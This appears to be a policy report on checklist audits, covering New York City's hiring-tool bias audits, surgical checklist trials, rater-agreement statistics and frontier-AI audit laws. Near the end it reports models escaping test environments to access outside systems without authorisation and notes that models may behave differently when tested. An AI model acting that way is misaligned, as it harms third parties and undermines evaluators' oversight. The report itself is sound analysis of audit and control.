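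The required audits also don't test validity, meaning whether a tool selects people who can do the job. A tool that picked applicants by lottery would have ratios close to 1 in a large sample but would be useless to the employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the city's rules don't specify whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Auditors can do more than the law requires. For example, the criteria in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* add governance and risk assessment, but a client who only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the extra work. The required calculations are simple enough to streamline with software, and in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe a program that their audit firm built to do this.

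### The case for the law, and changes in 2026

Local Law 144 was the first law of its kind, and one interviewee compared it to a "first pancake", which is usually awful but improves the next ones. The law has made public some selection rates that employers would probably have kept private, and researchers have used these rates to identify problems that later laws could avoid. Some auditors said the law had led clients to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff for the first time. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City.

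Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to change hiring by making employers reconsider whether they need the tools. This is plausible, but using fewer tools may not reduce discrimination, because human recruiters can be biased too, and the law requires no figures on them. None of these studies could measure whether hiring in the city became fairer.

The law does not appear to have changed. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page still pointed to the 2021 law and listed no amendment. But Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new division for research and analytics, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has made algorithmic decision-making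 an early focus. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the city was working on a more concrete strategy for regulating AI's effects on workers.

More staff would help with the failures the Comptroller found, such as misdirected complaints and careless reviews. When an employer has posted nothing, more staff would also make it easier to ask which tools it uses and how it weighs the scores. But an employer could still avoid an audit by giving a score slightly less weight than another hiring criterion. The department set that weight test in its own rule, so it could propose a broader test without waiting for the city council.

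Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has instead banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use AI in those decisions, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). A ban gives rejected applicants a clearer right than a published ratio does. But to prove a pattern of discrimination, they would probably still need the employer's own selection rates for each group, which a pooled audit in New York doesn't have to reveal.

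## Do checklists improve results, and do assessors who use them agree?

Researchers could not measure whether New York's bias audits made hiring fairer. The evidence on surgical checklists is much better, because hospitals count deaths and complications whether or not they use a checklist.

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The operating team goes through 19 items aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. The items include the patient's identity, antibiotics in the past hour, and a count of sponges and needles. It prompts people while they work, so it is closer to a developer's self-assessment than to an outside audit. But hospitals also record whether staff completed it, and an auditor would normally collect such records.

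### One checklist, two results

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist. Many other hospitals then adopted it, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used it. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison there on a much larger scale.

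| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| Share of day surgery | About 10% | About 61% |

Both falls in the eight hospitals were statistically significant, and neither was in Ontario.

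### Why the results differ

Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist and worked on the eight-hospital study, argues in *When checklists work and when they don’t* that many Ontario teams weren't using it. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported compliance of 99% or 100% in early 2013, but such figures can be badly wrong. British hospitals also reported almost universal adoption, but observers saw staff follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, said that "gaming is universal" (quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*).

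In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) compared video of 45 gynaecological operations at a Danish hospital with the patients' records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed them completing 47%. The researchers counted an item only if someone said it aloud, so staff may have done some checks silently. But the staff also knew about the cameras, which probably made them more careful. An auditor who sampled only the records could have estimated the recorded rate very accurately without learning that the rate on video was much lower.

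Poor use is a plausible explanation for the Ontario result, but supporters can blame any disappointing result on poor use, which makes it hard to refute the claim that the checklist works. Staff also used the checklist inconsistently in the hospitals where results improved. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps and found that staff performed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and only 57% afterward. At one hospital this figure barely changed, from 94.1% to 94.2%, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Something other than those six steps must have changed there, or the fall was partly due to chance. Haynes and colleagues suggest that team briefings may have helped, or that staff did better because they knew they were being watched (the Hawthorne effect).

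Gawande also considers the Ontario study too small and too short to detect a modest benefit, and this is right. The odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). That is compatible with a fall of about a fifth, but not with the halving in the original result. Gawande cites a programme in 74 US veterans' hospitals, with a day of team training, that reduced deaths by 18%. Ontario's figures are compatible with an effect of that size.

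Another possibility is that Ontario had less room to improve. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, Ontario's rates before the checklist were comparable to those that earlier studies reported after it. However, even among Ontario's inpatients, who had a higher risk of death than its day patients, the death rate fell only from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was not significant either.

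*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) instead argues that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. It cites earlier estimates that even perfect care would prevent well under half of surgical deaths. It also notes that staff tend to skip the checklist in the riskiest operations, so a study that counts only completed checklists will overstate the benefit. The second criticism doesn't apply to the eight-hospital study, which counted every enrolled patient. But the researchers there had also told each hospital about its weaknesses before introducing the checklist, so the checklist was not the only change.

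A randomised trial can deal with some of these problems. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, a few weeks apart. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could easily be chance. The 11.5% covers only operations in which staff used the whole checklist. Including the 820 other operations after its introduction raises the rate to about 12.4%, still a large improvement. The trial had only five groups, and orthopaedic cases rose from 33% of operations to 55%, so the researchers had to adjust for a different mix of patients.

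Together, the studies suggest that the surgical checklist prevents some complications when hospitals work hard at introducing it, and that the first study probably overstated the checklist's effect on deaths. Ontario's experience suggests that a mandate and a high reported completion rate may not be enough to improve results.

### Evidence on AI checklists

Research on AI checklists has mostly asked people what they think of them. *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a fairness checklist designed with the people who might use it. A summary by the Inclusive Design Research Centre says 48 practitioners took part. The main benefits they saw were that a checklist could turn improvised fairness work into a regular process and strengthen the position of an employee who raises a concern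 alone.

The researchers warn that people may misuse a checklist that isn't grounded in practitioners' needs, and that its effect may depend on the organisation's culture. A fairness checklist could become a formality if a company rewards a team only for launching on time, because the team would have every reason to fill it in the night before launch. A generic list makes this easier because many of its questions won't quite fit the product. *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, from a follow-up project by Madaio, Chen and colleagues, notes that general-purpose resources can lack the relevance or detail that teams need to use them.

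Evidence is also scarce for responsible AI tools more widely. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such tools by the user's role and the stage of the project. Kim and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the reviewed tools gave not even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. These tools may still work, and separate studies might exist for some of them, since the figure covers only evidence presented with the tool itself.

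### The Carnegie Mellon trial

Kim and colleagues tried to do better with their own assurance kit, the source of the maturity scale and one of the housing examples earlier in this report. An assessor first identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end-users and members of affected communities. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role is at each stage, from deciding whether AI is worth using to monitoring it after launch, so the assessor knows whom to press on which questions.

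The assessor then interviews these people, collects the data, code, models and documents, and uses the maturity scale to grade the process and outcome for each topic. The topics carry equal weight, despite the drawbacks of equal weights in any scoring rule. The whole system then receives one of four overall grades:

1. The assessor did not have enough access to judge.
2. Access was adequate, but the system falls short of baseline expectations.
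3. The system meets the baseline, but there is no evidence that it meets best practice.
4. The system meets best practice and the state of the art.

The first grade is a useful feature because it works like an auditor's disclaimer and keeps missing evidence separate from poor performance.

Two members of the research team tested the kit on two systems. One was a large private firm's tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already shut down. They interviewed four employees there and learned that leaders had pushed for an AI project despite having little evidence that it was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, and one employee described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

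The other was the public agency's housing tool, with seven interviewees. Three successive teams had worked on it, and one user found it hard to answer questions about work from long ago. That user, who had no technical background, wasn't sure their answers had helped.

The researchers also gave six experts from finance, the car industry and a non-profit a ten-minute presentation of the kit, then interviewed them. Most considered it sound and easy for a professional to learn, but one repeatedly called it too high-level, and another thought it less suitable for general-purpose AI. Three thought errors could arise, partly because assessors' skills and judgements differ, and one of the three warned that the errors could be "quite severe".

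Kim and colleagues call this evidence exploratory. They wanted to see whether assessors could use the kit and whether it would reveal real problems, and they do not claim that it causes improvement. Both pilots were retrospective. The researchers used the first pilot to help write the maturity scale and then applied the scale to that same pilot, so it was bound to fit fairly well. They found the experts through their own contacts and referrals. A university centre sponsored by PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance, helped fund the work.

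The pilots also had no comparison group. The complaints about the document tool are serious, but an experienced manager might have heard them without the kit by spending an hour with each of the same four employees. Because the researchers used only interviews, a strict assessor would arguably have given both systems the first grade.

### Measuring agreement

If two assessors give the same system different grades, the result depends partly on who did the audit. The percentage of items on which they agree, the obvious measure of agreement, can be high even when they agree on very few of the failures.

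Suppose two assessors each answer 100 items, each marks 80 as "met", and they agree on 80. If they had handed out those marks at random, both would say "met" on 64% of items (0.8 × 0.8) and both would say "not met" on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). They would agree on 68% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of the distance they could have gone:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

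A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The kappa here is only 0.375 because the assessors often disagreed about which items failed. They agreed that 70 items were met and 10 were not, and disagreed on the other 20. Each found 20 failures, but only 10 of those were the same.

The table keeps agreement at 80% and changes only how often the assessors say "met".

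| Share each assessor marks "met" | Agreement | Agreement by chance | Kappa | Failures found by both, out of 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 40 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.375 | 10 |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | −0.11 | 0 |

An audit firm could advertise 80% agreement for the last row, even though each assessor reports ten failures and they have none in common.

This matters a great deal when a certificate depends on one mandatory item. Suppose the same two assessors judge that item at 100 companies, with the results in the middle row. Of the 20 companies that fail with one assessor, ten pass with the other. A company that fails would therefore have an even chance of passing if it switched assessors, even if everyone acted honestly.

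Estimating kappa precisely takes many answers. If two assessors apply GAO's 31 practices to one system and get a kappa of about 0.375, the approximate 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.82, so their agreement could be anywhere from no better than chance to excellent. With ten systems and 310 answers, the interval narrows to roughly 0.24 to 0.51, or somewhat wider if answers about the same system are correlated. Kappa also falls when nearly every item is met, as the table shows, so researchers should publish the counts used to calculate it. For a scale with four grades, a weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between Basic and Intermediate as smaller than one between Lagging and Industry-Leading.

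High agreement doesn't make an answer correct. Two auditors who read the same Danish surgical records could agree on every item, with a kappa of 1, and both would greatly overestimate what the staff did.

Published figures of this kind would help buyers, but none of the frameworks described so far include them. GAO released its list without a trial on a working system. Kim and colleagues report substantial agreement between two researchers who separately analysed three interview transcripts, but that agreement was on the themes of the interviews, not on grades for an AI system. On grades, they report only the experts' expectation that assessors might be inconsistent.

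Collecting the missing data would take little extra work. The Netherlands Court of Audit already had at least two auditors rate each control. If auditors record their ratings before discussing them, an audit office can calculate kappa for every item and rewrite those with the lowest scores.

### Language models as assessors

A language model could go through a vendor's documents and answer every item on a checklist in minutes. A second assessment would then take almost no extra time or money, but agreement between the two would be easier to mistake for accuracy. Running the same model twice tests whether its answers are consistent, but a consistent model can repeat the same mistake. Two different models may also make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar material.

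Comparing a model with human assessors is better, provided that the comparison doesn't rely only on the raw percentage of agreement. If humans mark 90% of items as met, a model that marks every item as met will agree with them 90% of the time, but it will never find a failure and its kappa will be zero.

A fairer test would use files with known defects. Researchers could remove a bias test from some files, change the model version in others, and add a policy that contradicts the logs. They could then count how many defects the assessing model and the human assessors each find, and how many defect-free files each wrongly fails. Some files should contain polished but invented evidence, because a vendor that knows a model will read its documents can tailor them to pass. A person would still need to watch the work or test the system, because even a model that did well would be assessing only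 the paperwork.

### A trial that would settle more

Assessors may agree with one another without their audit changing anything. Kim and colleagues write that AI audits rarely lead to accountability. One reason they give, citing *AI auditing* (2024) by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, is that auditors concentrate on a model's outcomes and so fail to understand the organisation around it. GAO's audit of the Department of Homeland Security had nearly the opposite weakness. It changed how the department manages its tool, but outsiders cannot tell whether the tool works any better.

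Testing whether checklist audits reduce harm would require measuring harm with and without them. Kim and colleagues say a true test of their kit would be a randomised study over several years, in which organisations carry out the recommendations and researchers track whether the systems improve. They left this study for later work.

The Norwegian surgical trial is a good model for testing whether checklist audits reduce wrongly delayed benefits. A government could put its benefits agencies in random order and start the audits at a few more of them every three months. Each agency would supply results from before and after its first audit. Results from the agencies still waiting would show the effect of other changes, such as a better AI model from a shared vendor.

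The main outcome should be measured independently of the checklist and the agency's own records. Independent investigators who don't know which agencies have begun the audits could check a random sample of claims from every agency in every period. The analysis should include agencies that ignored the auditor's advice, because a real policy would include them too. Observers should also watch some of the caseworkers' reviews, so that if the audits failed to help, the researchers would know whether staff had followed the new procedures, which nobody could establish in Ontario.

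A useful addition would be a group of agencies where auditors test the system as they see fit, for the same number of hours but without a checklist. If those agencies improved just as much, the benefit probably came from expert attention rather than the checklist.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose the model wrongly flags 3.5% of honest claims, as in the earlier example, and the government wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 2.8%. A simple comparison of two groups would need about 9,800 honest claims in each if every claim were independent. But claims at one agency share a model and a staff, so they are partly alike. The required number grows by a factor of

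1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of claims sampled per agency and ρ is the correlation between them. With 500 claims per agency and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is about 6, and each group would need around 117 agencies. Comparing each agency with its own past can reduce this number. Rare disasters, such as a family losing its home after a wrong refusal, would still be too few to count, and researchers would have to study them case by case.

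The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat showed that such trials are possible, but finding participants may be harder in AI. One expert told Kim and colleagues that they could not "fathom any organization" they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Companies that volunteered would probably be better run than the rest. Public agencies are more promising because a government can assign them to take part.

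Haugen and colleagues note that researchers can no longer run a randomised trial of the surgical checklist in some countries, including the UK, because it is already national policy. A government that plans to make AI audits compulsory could still choose by lottery which organisations have to start first, leaving an unaudited group for comparison until all of them have to comply.

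## Can a checklist audit show that a frontier model is safe?

From 1 January 2028, Illinois law will require every large developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, to hire an outside auditor once a year. An auditor can use a checklist to establish whether a developer follows its own safety rules. Showing that the developer's latest model is safe takes much more evidence, which the law doesn't clearly require anyone to collect.

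A developer usually sets out these rules in a frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks. These frameworks typically cover cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control, in which a model acts in ways that its developer can't stop.

### Three claims an auditor could check

A developer might require staff to test each model on a set of expert questions about biological weapons before releasing it. If the model gets more than 60% right, the company must add filters against dangerous requests, and the filters must block at least 99% of attempts to get around them.

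| Claim | Evidence an auditor would need |
|---|---|
| The developer followed its framework | Dated test results for the version it released, results of the filter tests, and records of who approved the release |
| The framework is adequate | Reasons to think that a model below 60% is harmless and that blocking 99% is enough, plus a search for dangers the framework omits |
| The model's risk is acceptable | Attacks on the live system by skilled testers, checks on whether someone could steal the model, signs of real misuse, and a limit on how much risk is acceptable |

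A checklist works well for the claim about following the framework, because the auditor can pick several releases and look for the records of each. To check the 99% figure, the auditor would draw 299 attacks at random from an agreed set, and the filters would have to block all of them. As given earlier, 299 is the sample size needed to rule out a 1% failure rate.

A developer that passed would be complying with its own rule, but the rule might be a bad one, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

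1 − 0.99ᵏ,

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. The company could reduce this risk by closing accounts after a few blocked attempts, but an auditor who checked only compliance would have no reason to suggest it.

To judge whether the model's risk is acceptable, an auditor needs a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company or the public will accept. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model contributes to an attack that kills more than 50 people. The auditor would have to work out how an attack might happen and estimate how much the model helps at each step, because counting attacks would take too long. By the formula used earlier for sampling caseworkers' refusals, it would take about 30,000 years of comparable operation without an attack to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below the limit. Someone also has to set the limit, and an auditor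 has no special authority to do that for the people at risk.

### Twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the safety policies of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They wrote 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, grouped into four equally weighted areas.

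For each company and criterion, a researcher looked for matching commitments in the company's framework and gave a score between 0% (no mention) and 100% (fulfilled to the highest standard). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Two other researchers then reviewed all 780 scores.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. The last column of the table shows what a company would score if it copied the best commitment anyone had made on each criterion.

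| Area | Median | Best company | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

Stelling and colleagues deliberately set a standard that no AI company yet meets, so the particular gaps are more informative than the low totals. Several would make an audit difficult. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining what counts as meaningful. None scored above 10% for a measurable safeguard against misuse, like the 99% in the example. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars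 in damage, but didn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

Some commitments also depended on competitors. Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival had built an equally dangerous model without them, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. An auditor checking whether Anthropic had used this clause properly would need to know what the rival's model could do and how well the rival protected it.

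### Commitments to audits

Stelling and colleagues scored internal and external audit separately. The table gives both scores for eight of the companies. The other four, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic and Naver, scored 0% on internal audit.

| Company | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | 25% | 90% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% |
| Cohere | 0% | 25% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 10% |
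| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% |

Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Stelling and colleagues point out that such a review does not assess how effective the company's controls are. In the biological weapons example, the reviewer would confirm that staff tested the filters and that the right manager approved the release. The company would pass even if the test used only old attacks that every filter now blocks.

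Anthropic nevertheless earned 75% for external audit. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, earned 90% for promising yearly outside audits of its compliance with its framework and outside advice on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. A high score in this column therefore doesn't mean an outsider tests whether the controls work. The paper discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework.

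Because the totals are averages, a high score in one area can hide a low score in another. A company with the median score in every area could raise its governance score to 75% by adopting its peers' best commitments on committees, audits and reporting. Its total would rise to about 32%, nearly as high as Anthropic's, even if it never stated how much risk it would accept. Rankings also depend on the criteria. Meta scored 21% here and Google DeepMind 20%, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it looked at more than the written frameworks.

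The study covers what companies promised, and their practice may be better or worse. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. Another company might test carefully and publish little about it. An auditor with access to internal records could check what each company had done, which is a good reason to have audits even if they cover only compliance.

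### When the framework changes

The scores are for frameworks from 2025, so they are a poor guide to what any company promises now. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version used in the study and dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, though it explained its reasons at length. Other companies explained their changes less. In February 2025, xAI committed to outside tests of its safeguards, but by August it said only that it might show outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced the names of three oversight councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

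Companies should be able to correct mistakes in their own rules. But a developer that is about to break a rule can delete it and then pass an audit against the new text. An auditor should therefore judge each release against the framework in force on the day of release, and report any requirement that the company weakened shortly before it would have applied.

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed in May, gives the details of the audit. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no amendment by the House, which approved the bill 110–0, so the signed law should have the same terms.

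The law's audit duty applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, including revenue from affiliates. From 2028 these companies must publish and follow a framework that describes how they approach ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, ways to reduce risk, security for unreleased models, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

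The auditor checks compliance with this part of the law and assesses the company's internal controls in detail. The law therefore gives auditors a firm basis for checking whether a developer kept its promises. It gives them a much weaker basis for judging whether those promises are adequate, because a company has to describe its thresholds but nobody has to approve them. A developer that sets a very high threshold and follows it would comply.

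How far the audit goes beyond procedure depends on what a "detailed assessment" of internal controls means in practice. One auditor might have skilled testers attack the filters, while another might confirm that a senior employee is responsible for the filters and has enough staff. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but they have little agreed practice to follow for frontier models.

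The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. It may require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises and take no notes away. The law does not mention a right to query a model, train it further or examine its internals. An auditor could argue that assessing a control on a model's output requires querying the model, but a developer might disagree.

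The developer chooses and pays the auditor, as polluting plants did under Gujarat's old audit system. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. These officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the secret. In one respect, this is far more open than what New York City requires for hiring tools, because readers will see the auditor's methods and any material departures from the rules. However, the developer has the most to hide, and it decides, at least at first, what to redact.

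The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins. For companies of this size, the publicity may matter more than the fine.

### California and New York

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. All three laws rely on frameworks that developers write for themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) identifies independent verification as the main new requirement in Illinois, and Latham & Watkins confirm that California and New York have no equivalent.

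SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Stelling and colleagues write that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies an incentive to make vague commitments, because a company that promises to block 99% of attacks risks a fine if it blocks 98%, but would have little to fear if it had promised only "appropriate safeguards".

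*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing too fast for detailed rules. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, while public bodies have powers to verify the claims. This is a sensible way to start when officials know less than the companies do. But verification is less developed, and the report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. The state's planned register of auditors may help it find qualified people, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire auditors.

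The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that large developers will have to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a two-page accord. Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements.

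Each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits, which Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes in detail:

1. Controls on a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and use, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats and unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
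3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

This would be a large change from the companies' 2025 frameworks. In the SaferAI study, OpenAI, Meta and NVIDIA scored 0% on internal audit, and Anthropic scored highest of the six companies, at 25%. The arrangement resembles the Three Lines Model that internal auditors use, but adds an outsider.

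The outsider assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". That goes further than checking for signatures, since a filter that lets through attacks it was meant to stop would fail. But the company decides what its filters are meant to stop, and if that is only casual misuse, they can pass without stopping a determined attacker.

Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, complains that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The two news accounts support the point, as neither mentions such rules. They also don't mention a right of access for the auditor or a duty to publish the results.

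In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, was more favourable. It called the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, but noted that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The signatories left open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

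| | What an outsider audits | Criteria | Access | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the framework rules, and internal controls, every year from 2028 | The developer's own framework and the law's disclosure rules | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The public and state officials, with redactions |
| California SB 53 | No required audit | The developer's own framework, if the state alleges a violation | Not applicable | The public sees the framework, but there is no audit report |
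| New York RAISE Act | No required audit | Not applicable | Not applicable | As in California |
| White House accord | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work | The company's own intentions | None stated in the news accounts | A committee of the board |

### Why a fixed list fits these models badly

The benefits agency's model did one job, and its auditor could sample that work. People use a frontier model for thousands of tasks, and its abilities can change between audits. If a developer released a new version every two months, an auditor who examined only the January version would have no direct evidence about the other five released that year.

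A model can become more dangerous even if it doesn't change, because users may connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, and criminals may learn from one another how to get round its filters. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' growing skill. Most also failed to address how the model could become more capable through improvements after training, such as fine-tuning or extra software around it.

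Some hazards may not be on the list. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% on commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%. In its earlier framework, OpenAI acknowledged that its list was almost certainly incomplete and committed to having a team identify new categories of risk. It had dropped that commitment by the time of the study.

The Illinois law also uses a list to define catastrophic risk. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve weapons, a model committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. This definition would exclude a chatbot that slowly worsened the mental health of a million users, though its narrow scope keeps the audit manageable.

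Recent incidents show that safety testing can itself create hazards. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A developer could truthfully answer "yes" to a checklist item on whether it tests for hacking ability while the test was putting outsiders at risk. The accord's language on unintended access to systems covers this type of incident, and an item about isolating test environments can now be added to a checklist, but only after the incidents have happened.

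Test results can also be a poor guide to what a model does in use. A model may fail a task in a test but succeed when a user gives it more time, a web browser and several attempts. Conversely, a model that answers biology exam questions well may be little help to someone in a laboratory. Models may also act differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Graded levels of assurance

One remedy is to report how deep an audit went. In 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even against attempts at deception. Readers could then tell two weeks of interviews from a year of deep access, which they can't do when a system is described only as "audited".

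The levels would be especially useful in Illinois, where two reports might reach the same conclusion from very different evidence. Their weakness is that many readers will take a higher level to mean a safer model, when it means only that the auditor can be more confident in the findings. A thorough audit might show with high confidence that a model is dangerous. Developers also have little reason to pay for a higher level unless a law, customer or insurer requires it, and the higher levels require access that auditors cannot currently demand.

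### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a stated setting. Its author starts from a specific claim, such as "releasing this model to the public will not significantly help anyone make a biological weapon", and breaks it down into smaller claims that evidence can support. Stelling and colleagues describe three types of argument that developers typically use:

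- **Inability:** the model lacks the dangerous capability.
- **Control:** safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had the capability.
- **Alignment:** the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

To make an inability argument, the fictional developer would need evidence that a model scoring below 60% gives a novice no real help, perhaps from an experiment comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. If the model scores 75%, the developer needs a control argument showing that the filters stop repeated attacks, that staff notice and block persistent attackers, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without filters. A checklist could cover all of these, but a safety case also has to explain why they are enough together.

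This makes safety cases the best of the four remedies for judging whether risk is acceptable, because the auditor has a claim to challenge. The auditor can also look for a missing step, which is hard to do with a list of separate answers. But each step adds doubt. If an argument depends on five independent claims and the auditor is 95% confident in each, the confidence that all five hold is only about 77%, which is lower than five ticks on a checklist would suggest.

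The developer also writes the safety case, so it may stop looking once it has enough supporting evidence. Outside reviewers can counter this by writing the strongest case that the model is unsafe. In 2025, few frameworks came close to a full argument. Google DeepMind got the highest score, 50%, for linking its thresholds to its safeguards, but no company showed in advance that its thresholds and safeguards together would keep risk below a stated limit. Evidence about loss of control is even weaker. The median company scored 6% on measures against it, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mostly described goals or research they intended to do.

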